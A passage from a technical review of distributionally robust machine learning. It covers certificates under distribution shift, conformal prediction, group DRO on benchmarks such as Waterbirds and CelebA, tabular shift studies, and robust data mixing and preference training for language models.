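In a two-dimensional Gaussian example, Weber and colleagues compared their Hellinger bound with the Wasserstein certificates of Sinha and colleagues and of Cranko and colleagues. Both certificates became loose as the networks grew, while the Hellinger bound hardly changed. But the test favoured the Hellinger bound, because it shifted all inputs by the same vector, and broad Gaussian distributions still overlap after a small shift. If fog changes every photograph, the distributions of clear and foggy photographs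 may hardly overlap. Their Hellinger distance is then close to 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, which is why Kumar and colleagues prefer a distance based on how far the inputs move.

### Combining verification with a shift bound

Network verification can also provide a certificate, by proving that a network's output satisfies some condition for every input in a region. Exact verification of a ReLU network can take exponentially long, so faster verifiers replace each unit with simple upper and lower bounds and pass these through the layers. The resulting bounds on the output are valid but may be too loose to show whether the condition holds.

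Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose using such a verifier to bound the network's Lipschitz constant L_f. If the loss has Lipschitz constant L_ℓ in the network's output and the inputs shift by a type-1 Wasserstein distance of at most ρ, their certificate is

expected loss after the shift ≤ expected loss before it + ρ·L_ℓ·L_f

This is the familiar Lipschitz penalty, with a verifier supplying the constant. However, the proof has a gap. It assumes covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label at a given input does not. When the proof compares the losses at two inputs, it uses the first input's label probabilities for both, which covariate shift does not justify.

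A constant classifier shows that the bound can fail. Suppose inputs at 0.1 always have label +1, inputs at −0.1 always have label −1, and the loss is half the hinge loss. The classifier outputs 1 everywhere, so L_f = 0. If the share of inputs at −0.1 rises from 10% to 90%, the average loss rises from 0.1 to 0.9, but the bound stays at 0.1. The bound holds if every input keeps its label as it moves, as in a Wasserstein ball with fixed labels. In that case, unlabelled data from the new environment are not enough to measure ρ, although Gokavarapu and colleagues use them for this in a worked example.

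The link to verification has a second gap. One lemma derives a Lipschitz constant from the range of the output over a region, even though a function with a small range can still be steep. For example, a ripple of height 0.1 on the interval from −1 to 1 can have slopes of 1 and −1, but the lemma gives a constant of 0.1. The certificate therefore needs a verifier that bounds slopes directly.

The paper's introduction also says there will be a term for sampling error, but the later theorems do not derive one. The paper includes worked examples but no experiments. The largest example is a network with 12,000 weights, which the paper estimates would take about 48,000 multiplications and additions to verify. The proposal is best read as a plan for combining two existing tools, and it does not show that the resulting bounds would be useful for a deep network.

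### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction certifies a set of possible labels instead of a single answer. It first scores each labelled calibration example, using a measure such as 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the true label. To cover 90% of cases, it sets a threshold at about the 90th percentile of these scores. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.95, for example, the set contains all labels with a probability of at least 5%.

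When new examples come from the same distribution as the calibration data, the set contains the true label with at least 90% probability, whatever the model or the distribution. This probability, called the coverage, is an average over possible calibration sets, so it can be lower for a particular calibration set. A stronger, two-level guarantee requires at least 90% coverage for, say, 90% of calibration sets. With K = 1,000, raising the percentile from 90 to about 93.4 is enough.

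Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that DRO can give the same two-level guarantee by a different correction. They put a type-infinity Wasserstein ball of radius r around the calibration scores. No score in the ball moves by more than r, so the worst-case percentile is the observed one plus r. DRO therefore adds r to the threshold, whereas conformal prediction raises the percentile level. The conformal correction holds for any distribution, but the certified DRO radius depends on the lowest density of the scores. That density is usually unknown, so in practice users tune r and lose the guarantee.

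On ordinary ImageNet images, standard conformal prediction averaged 90.1% coverage, but only 54.7% of calibration sets reached 90%. With the higher percentile, all calibration sets reached 90%, and the average prediction set grew from 1.8 labels to 2.7. With DRO at r = 0.03, 96.5% of calibration sets reached 90%, but in 6% of trials the threshold exceeded 1 and the prediction set contained all 1,000 labels.

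If a shift moves every score by at most η, adding η to the threshold restores the guarantee. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also allows a share ρ of the scores to move any distance. The percentile level must then also rise by ρ, plus a small finite-sample correction. This guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, and Long and colleagues extended it to the two-level form. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which applies the approach to safe planning, interprets the added η as the largest change in score that a small local perturbation can cause.

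### Where coverage fails on ImageNet-C

Long and colleagues tested these corrections on ImageNet-C, which adds artificial corruptions to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. They calibrated on 1,000 clean images and tested on 49,000 corrupted ones, with a target of 90% coverage. Under Gaussian noise, the coverage of standard conformal prediction fell from 87% at severity 1 to 50% at severity 5. The results for motion blur at severity 1 were:

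| Method | Allowed shift | Average coverage | Calibration sets reaching 90% | Median set size | Trials with all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal | None | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0% |
| Two-level conformal | η = 0.008 | 94.8% | 100% | 4.4 | 3% |
| DRO | η = 0.008 | 91.8% | 73.0% | 2.7 | 3.5% |
| Average-coverage conformal | η = 0.002, ρ = 0.02 | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 | 0% |
| Two-level conformal | η = 0.002, ρ = 0.02 | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 | 0% |
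| DRO | η = 0.002, ρ = 0.02 | 96.7% | 98.0% | 10.7 | 34% |

Of the methods that gave useful prediction sets, the two-level conformal method with both allowances was the most reliable. It kept its guarantee at severities 1 and 2 for Gaussian noise, motion blur and fog, but lost it as the corruption grew. The corresponding DRO method degraded more slowly, and at severity 5 about 40% of its calibration sets still reached the target, but only because many of its prediction sets contained every label.

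Long and colleagues chose η and ρ so that the average-coverage method would reach 90% at severity 1, so the test at that severity is not fully independent. The result at severity 2 is better evidence that the allowance covers shifts beyond the one used to set it. At higher severities the shift exceeds the allowance, and the theorem no longer applies.

A larger allowance would restore coverage but enlarge the sets. The scores cannot exceed 1, and many thresholds are already close to that limit, so set sizes grow steeply with η and more slowly with ρ. Scores without an upper limit do not have this problem. For predicted vehicle positions, Long and colleagues calibrated on cars driving straight and tested on turning cars. Standard conformal prediction covered 66.9% of the true positions. Allowing a shift of 8 metres raised coverage to 91.8% and increased the radius of the predicted region from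 20 to 31 metres.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Shift covered | Access to the model | Tightness | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Limited average movement of inputs, labels fixed | Predictions on noisy inputs | Attained by some linear classifiers; constant for invariant noise | CIFAR-10 |
| Weber and colleagues | Reweighting and a limited share of new data | Losses | Exact for error over the whole ball, loose for specific shifts | ImageNet |
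| Gokavarapu and colleagues | Limited average movement of inputs, labels fixed | All weights | Depends on the Lipschitz bound | None |
| Long and colleagues | Limited movement of scores, with a share ρ exempt | Scores | Sets grow with the allowance | ImageNet-C |

The choice of method depends mainly on the expected shift. A change in class proportions has an infinite distance in the smoothing method, which does not allow labels to change, but it can have a small Hellinger distance. A change in colour balance usually has a small distance in the smoothing method and a large Hellinger distance. Conformal prediction can handle both shifts if their effect on the scores stays within the allowance, but it guarantees coverage rather than accuracy, so a set of ten labels counts as a success if it contains the right one.

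### The unknown distance

A common objection to all these certificates is that the user must state a distance to a future distribution that nobody has seen. Noise that makes the classifier invariant to a shift, such as a change in hue or colour balance, avoids this problem. But someone must identify the transformation in advance, and a certificate for hue and colour balance does not cover an image that is also blurred.

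In other cases the distance has a known limit. A data owner who perturbs images before release may have to keep the changes invisible, and past records may show how much class proportions vary. One can then use the certificate to find the largest distance that keeps the error acceptable. If a classifier has 10% error and the application tolerates 20%, the Hellinger bound allows a distance of 0.1. For two equally common classes, this corresponds to a change in the mix from 50:50 to 36:64, and a user may be able to judge whether such a change is plausible. A general Hellinger distance between two sets of photographs has no such interpretation.

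Estimating the distance from new data is harder. Weber and colleagues note that unlabelled data would be enough in principle under covariate shift, but estimating Hellinger distances for realistic data remains largely an open problem. Conformal scores are single numbers, so distances between their distributions are easier to estimate, but computing the scores requires the true labels.

Long and colleagues suggest setting the allowance from prior knowledge or extra validation data, or varying it to see how quickly the prediction sets grow. They accept that every method of this kind makes assumptions, and they list estimating the allowance and including the estimation error in the guarantee as an open problem. With enough labelled data from the new environment, one could measure accuracy there directly or recalibrate the threshold. The certificates are therefore most useful before such data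 exist, when the stated distance is also hardest to justify.

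## Worst-group training and results on real distribution shifts

Hu and colleagues let the adversary reweight only whole categories of examples, within a chosen radius. Group DRO also allows reweighting only of whole groups but has no radius limit, so its ambiguity set contains every mixture of a few known groups.

### Minimising the highest group loss

Suppose the training data come from m groups, and let R_g(w) be the average loss of model w on group g. A mixture that gives group g the weight q_g has the expected loss Σ q_g R_g(w). This weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is on the worst group. The training problem is therefore

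min over w of max over g of R_g(w)

The user must choose groups instead of a radius. Every training example needs a group label, but the model can make predictions without one.

For example, suppose the model is a single number w that predicts a target, with squared loss. Group A makes up 90% of the data and always has target 0, while group B always has target 1. ERM gives w = 0.1, with losses of 0.01 on A and 0.81 on B. Group DRO gives w = 0.5, with a loss of 0.25 on both groups. The average loss rises from 0.09 to 0.25.

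### The online algorithm

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave a training algorithm that updates the model and the group weights together. Each step has three parts:

1. Draw a group g at random, then an example from that group, and compute its loss ℓ.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q·ℓ), then divide all the group weights by their sum.
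3. Replace w with w − η_w·q_g·∇ℓ, where the gradient is with respect to w.

The step sizes η_q and η_w control how fast the group weights and the model change. Starting from the ERM solution with equal weights, η_q = 1 and η_w = 0.2, two updates might go as follows:

| Step | Group drawn | Loss | Weight on A | Weight on B | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 1 | B | 0.810 | 0.308 | 0.692 | 0.349 |
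| 2 | A | 0.122 | 0.334 | 0.666 | 0.302 |

In the first step, the weight on B becomes 0.5 × exp(0.81) = 1.124, which is normalised to 1.124 / 1.624 = 0.692. The gradient is 2(0.1 − 1) = −1.8, so w increases by 0.2 × 0.692 × 1.8 = 0.249. In the second step, the loss on A is small, so its weight hardly changes and w moves back only a little. After two steps, the highest group loss has fallen from 0.81 to 0.49.

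For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the worst-group loss of the model averaged over T steps approaches the best possible value at rate 1/√T. The constants are large, so in this example, with w kept between 0 and 1, the theorem bounds the expected gap by 0.27 after 10,000 steps and 0.027 after a million. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, which was unstable in some settings. Their gradual updates add less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training.

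### Tests on birds, faces and sentences

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold for most training examples but not in general. In each of their three datasets, the groups are the combinations of the label with a misleading attribute:

| Dataset | Label | Misleading attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
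| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral to another | Negation words such as "never" | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation |

They made Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, while CelebA contains celebrity photographs. They fine-tuned ResNet50, an image network, on the first two datasets and BERT, a language model, on the third. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, over the whole test distribution and on the worst group:

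| Dataset and training | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
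| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly, even in the worst group. Group DRO then raised worst-group test accuracy by less than a point on MultiNLI and not at all on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO does not help networks that fit all their training data, but it still raised accuracy by 17 points on Waterbirds.

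Group DRO's gains over ERM were much larger with early stopping or, on the image datasets, with a squared-norm penalty thousands of times stronger than the default. But comparing the two methods under the same regularisation exaggerates the gains, because strong regularisation made ERM worse on the rare groups. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

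### Why group DRO needs regularisation

If a network's loss is below 0.001 on every training example, its average loss is below 0.001 in every group, so it is almost optimal for both ERM and group DRO. The algorithm also barely changes the group weights, because a loss near zero multiplies a group's weight by about exp(0) = 1. In the example with targets 0 and 1, a flexible model could memorise every training target. Both groups' training losses would then be zero, however badly the model predicted new members of group B.

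The same applies to an f-divergence ball, whose variance penalty is zero when all the losses are zero. A Wasserstein adversary can still move the inputs to points with higher loss, and Sagawa and colleagues note that this keeps the training loss of Sinha and colleagues' method above zero.

On CelebA, the standard ERM network classified 99.9% of the worst group correctly in training but only 41.1% in testing. The problem was therefore poor generalisation from a small group, which reweighting cannot correct once the network has memorised the group. Strong regularisation reduces the difference between training and test accuracy. It also prevents the network from fitting every example, so the training objective determines which groups it fits. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM classified 35.7% of its worst training group correctly, and group DRO classified 97.5% correctly.

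For a linear classifier and a type-1 Wasserstein ball, the norm-penalised loss is equivalent to the robust objective. In group DRO, the penalty is separate from the robust objective, which needs regularisation to work. The right form of regularisation depends on the model. Early stopping helped BERT on MultiNLI, but a stronger norm penalty did not.

Even regularised networks generalise less well from small groups. In the penalised Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and testing in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to the loss of each group, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 examples and 0.04 to that of a group of 3,000, so the small group gets more weight in training. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6%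 to 90.5% on Waterbirds and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

### Balancing the groups instead

A simpler remedy is to sample every group equally often. This fixes the weights in advance, whereas group DRO adjusts them to the losses. Sagawa and colleagues tuned both methods over the same range of penalties and stopping times, with these worst-group accuracies:

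| Dataset | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On the two image datasets, equal sampling achieved most of the gain over ERM. It failed on MultiNLI, apparently because it overemphasised the rare group.

For convex losses, some fixed set of group weights always makes the robust solution a minimiser of the weighted average loss. For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. Suppose training can choose among three models whose losses on two groups are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). The third has the lowest worst-group loss. Its weighted average is 0.6 for any weights that sum to one, but one of the first two always has an average of at most 0.5, so weighted training never chooses the third. Even for convex losses, finding the right weights requires solving the robust problem.

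In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022) nevertheless found that sampling groups equally, or discarding data until all groups had the same size, matched more elaborate methods on standard benchmarks. Balancing was also faster and had fewer settings to tune. However, discarding would leave only 224 of the 4,795 training examples in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA. They also found that group labels mattered more for choosing among trained models than for training them.

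In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network by ERM and then retrained only its final layer on a small group-balanced dataset. This matched or outperformed existing methods on benchmarks such as Waterbirds and CelebA. The result suggests that ERM networks often learn the relevant features but give too much weight to misleading ones, in which case robust training of the whole network is unnecessary.

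### Inferring the groups

Many datasets have no group labels, so several methods try to infer them. JTT trains an initial model and gives more weight to the examples it misclassifies. GEORGE clusters the network's internal representations within each class and applies group DRO to the clusters. BPA and SPARE also reweight or resample inferred groups, and SPARE uses the network's outputs early in training to find them.

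Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) applied this idea to tabular foundation models in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*. These models are pretrained networks that take a table of labelled rows and predict the label of a new row. TabPFN, for example, assigns an attention weight to each labelled row, and its probability for a class is the total weight on rows of that class.

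In a simulation with four groups, two of which made up 90% of the training data, TabPFN's accuracy averaged about 66% over the groups but was about 31% on the worst. For rows from the two rare groups, typically 23% of the attention went to labelled rows from their own group. Kim and colleagues inferred groups by clustering TabPFN's representations within each class, and used group DRO to train a small component that rescales the new row's representation before TabPFN computes the attention weights. This raised the rare groups' share of attention on their own group to 56%.

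The rescaling works because the ratio of two rows' attention weights depends on a sum over the coordinates of the representation. If two coordinates contribute 1.5 and −0.5, the first row gets e¹ ≈ 2.7 times the weight of the second. Halving the first contribution and doubling the second changes the sum to −0.25, and the ratio falls to about 0.78. The component has 8,320 parameters, 0.016% of the model.

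Kim and colleagues also tried a second ambiguity set, which combines a type-infinity Wasserstein ball on the inputs with mixtures of label distributions. TabPFN produces these label distributions from different subsets of the training data. On five datasets concerning incomes, bank marketing, credit defaults, online shopping and taxi journeys, the average accuracies without true group labels were:

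| Method | Mean over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM neural network | 72.1 | 44.7 |
| XGBoost (tree ensemble) | 72.9 | 46.0 |
| TabPFN | 73.8 | 47.9 |
| TabPFN, ordinary fine-tuning | 73.9 | 48.0 |
| SPARE | 70.0 | 52.0 |
| BPA | 62.0 | 52.1 |
| GEORGE | 72.7 | 62.9 |
| TabPFN, group DRO | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| TabPFN, second ambiguity set | 79.1 | 69.3 |

Group DRO gained 24.6 points over the original TabPFN on the worst group. Nearly all of this gain came from the change of objective, since training the same component with ERM gave only 47.3%. The method gained between 15 and 22 points when applied to four other tabular foundation models.

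The mean weights all groups equally, so it does not measure the effect on ordinary accuracy. The evaluation groups are also defined by both an attribute and the label, and each inferred group contains only one class. Some of the gain may therefore come from giving more weight to rare classes, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

The gains were smaller on ACS Income, a prediction task based on US census data. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.8% to 71.1% when the training and test data came from the same state, and from 64.2% to 68.3% when they came from different states. Both robust methods did worse than the original TabPFN whenever the training data came from Massachusetts. When the test data also came from there, group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy from 77.0% to 70.9%.

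### Why accuracy falls on natural shifts

In those experiments, the test groups were combinations of known attributes and labels. Moving a model to another state or city can also change the relationship between inputs and labels, which is called conditional shift. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, separated this from covariate shift, in which only the distribution of inputs changes. They trained 22 kinds of model in more than 86,000 configurations, using census and traffic data.

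To separate the two kinds of shift, they compared the source and the target on a shared distribution of inputs. If an input has density p in the source and q in the target, its shared density is proportional to pq/(p + q), which is zero for inputs that occur in only one of the two. Under the shared distribution, any difference in loss between source and target must come from a difference in how labels depend on inputs. Changes in loss between the shared distribution and the source or target measure the effect of covariate shift.

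The table shows how much XGBoost's accuracy fell under seven shifts. The last column gives R², the share of the variation in target accuracy that a straight-line fit on source accuracy explains across all the configurations:

| Task and shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to conditional shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
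| Taxi journeys, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the covariate shift from younger to older people artificially, by resampling the data. Conditional shift was more common in the natural data. It caused over half of the fall in accuracy in 87% of the 169 source-target pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, found the same tendency in 7,650 pairs from three tabular datasets. They contrast this with image data, where covariate shift dominates. A photograph usually contains enough information to determine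 its label, but a table often lacks variables that affect the outcome.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) gives more support for using source accuracy as a guide to target accuracy. Across 15 tasks and 19 kinds of model, the correlation between the two was 0.81 (an R² of about 0.66). Robust methods could reduce the gap between them, but they lowered source accuracy. A smaller gap does not necessarily mean better performance on the target. For example, if robust training changed source accuracy from 85% to 80% and target accuracy from 75% to 74%, the gap would narrow from 10 points to 6, but the model would be worse on both.

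### Robust methods on natural shifts

No method was best across the seven shifts Liu and colleagues studied. Tree ensembles such as XGBoost were competitive but still lost much of their accuracy. DRO methods' results varied greatly with their settings. Methods designed for class imbalance or fairness performed about as well as the XGBoost models they were based on.

By August 2025 the study had grown to eight datasets, 172 source-target pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. *Management Science* published it in 2026 as *Rethinking distribution shifts*, and Li and colleagues cite it as a benchmark of DRO across diverse shifts. The robust methods did no better overall than ordinary ones. The type of model and its settings affected accuracy more than the ambiguity set or its radius did.

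One explanation is that the worst-case distributions do not resemble the real targets. In *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, a set of slides on about 10,000 DRO models, Namkoong reports that training tree ensembles on the worst-case distribution from a Kullback–Leibler ball improved accuracy in the worst of 50 states but greatly reduced overall accuracy across the states. Limiting the adversary to a few chosen variables did not solve the problem, because performance depended heavily on which variables it could change.

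These results are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues, who gained more than 20 points by changing the objective, because the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues measured the lowest accuracy among groups defined partly by label, where ERM does badly because some groups are rare. Liu and colleagues measured overall accuracy on a target where the same inputs often had different labels than in the training data. Group DRO can raise accuracy on a rare group that is present in the training data, but it cannot learn a relationship that holds only in the target.

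Better data can supply a relationship missing from the original data. Liu and colleagues compared California with Puerto Rico and found the strongest conditional shift in occupations that depend on language, but the original model had no language variable. Adding a variable for English ability raised accuracy in Puerto Rico from 71.4% to 79.7% and hardly changed accuracy in California. They describe this as an illustration rather than a rigorous analysis, and they needed labelled data from Puerto Rico to find the variable.

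Computation is another obstacle to using DRO. *DRO* (2025), which introduces a Python library for these methods, attributes their limited use in practice to a lack of general software. Popular Wasserstein problems can be slow to solve exactly, even for linear models.

### Using several levels of robustness together

Because one level of robustness is hard to choose, one option is to train several models at different levels. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* to measure how uncertain a prediction is. Each model learns from a different share of each batch, made up of the examples with the highest losses, which approximates CVaR. With five models and the default settings, the shares are 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100%. The last model uses every example, as in ERM.

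For each class, the highest and lowest probabilities from the five models form an interval. A wide interval means that the prediction depends on how much shift the training allowed for. This method detected inputs from a different distribution better than ordinary ensembles, whose members differ only in their random starting weights, and was also better at deciding when to withhold predictions on medical data. Both results concern recognising uncertain cases, so they do not show that any single DRO model classifies shifted data more accurately.

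### Language models

Group DRO can also set the proportions of different sources in a language model's training data. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses an ambiguity set of all mixtures of the sources, such as web pages, books and computer code. Raw losses would give too much weight to sources that are hard to predict however well a model learns them, so the method uses excess loss, the amount by which a model's loss exceeds that of a reference model. If the model's loss is 3.1 on books and 1.8 on code, and the reference model's is 3.0 on books and 1.5 on code, the excess losses are 0.1 and 0.3, so code gains weight although its raw loss is lower.

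Xie and colleagues ran group DRO on a model with 280 million parameters and averaged the weights of the data sources over the run. They then used those averages as sampling proportions to train a model with 8 billion parameters in the ordinary way. The baseline was a model of the same size trained with the default proportions of The Pile, a large public text collection. The model trained with the new proportions had 6.5 points higher average accuracy on downstream tasks and reached the baseline's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Because the large model was not trained with a robust objective, the result supports group DRO as a way to choose data but is little evidence about whether it protects against a later shift.

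Preference training adjusts a language model to favour the responses that people prefer, but different groups may prefer different responses. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, used all mixtures of the groups' preference data as the ambiguity set. As in Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm, groups with higher losses receive more weight during training. Compared with non-robust preference training, the method reduced the loss and improved the accuracy of predicted preferences for the worst-off groups on survey data about opinions in different countries. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* uses a Wasserstein ball instead, so it needs a radius but no group labels.
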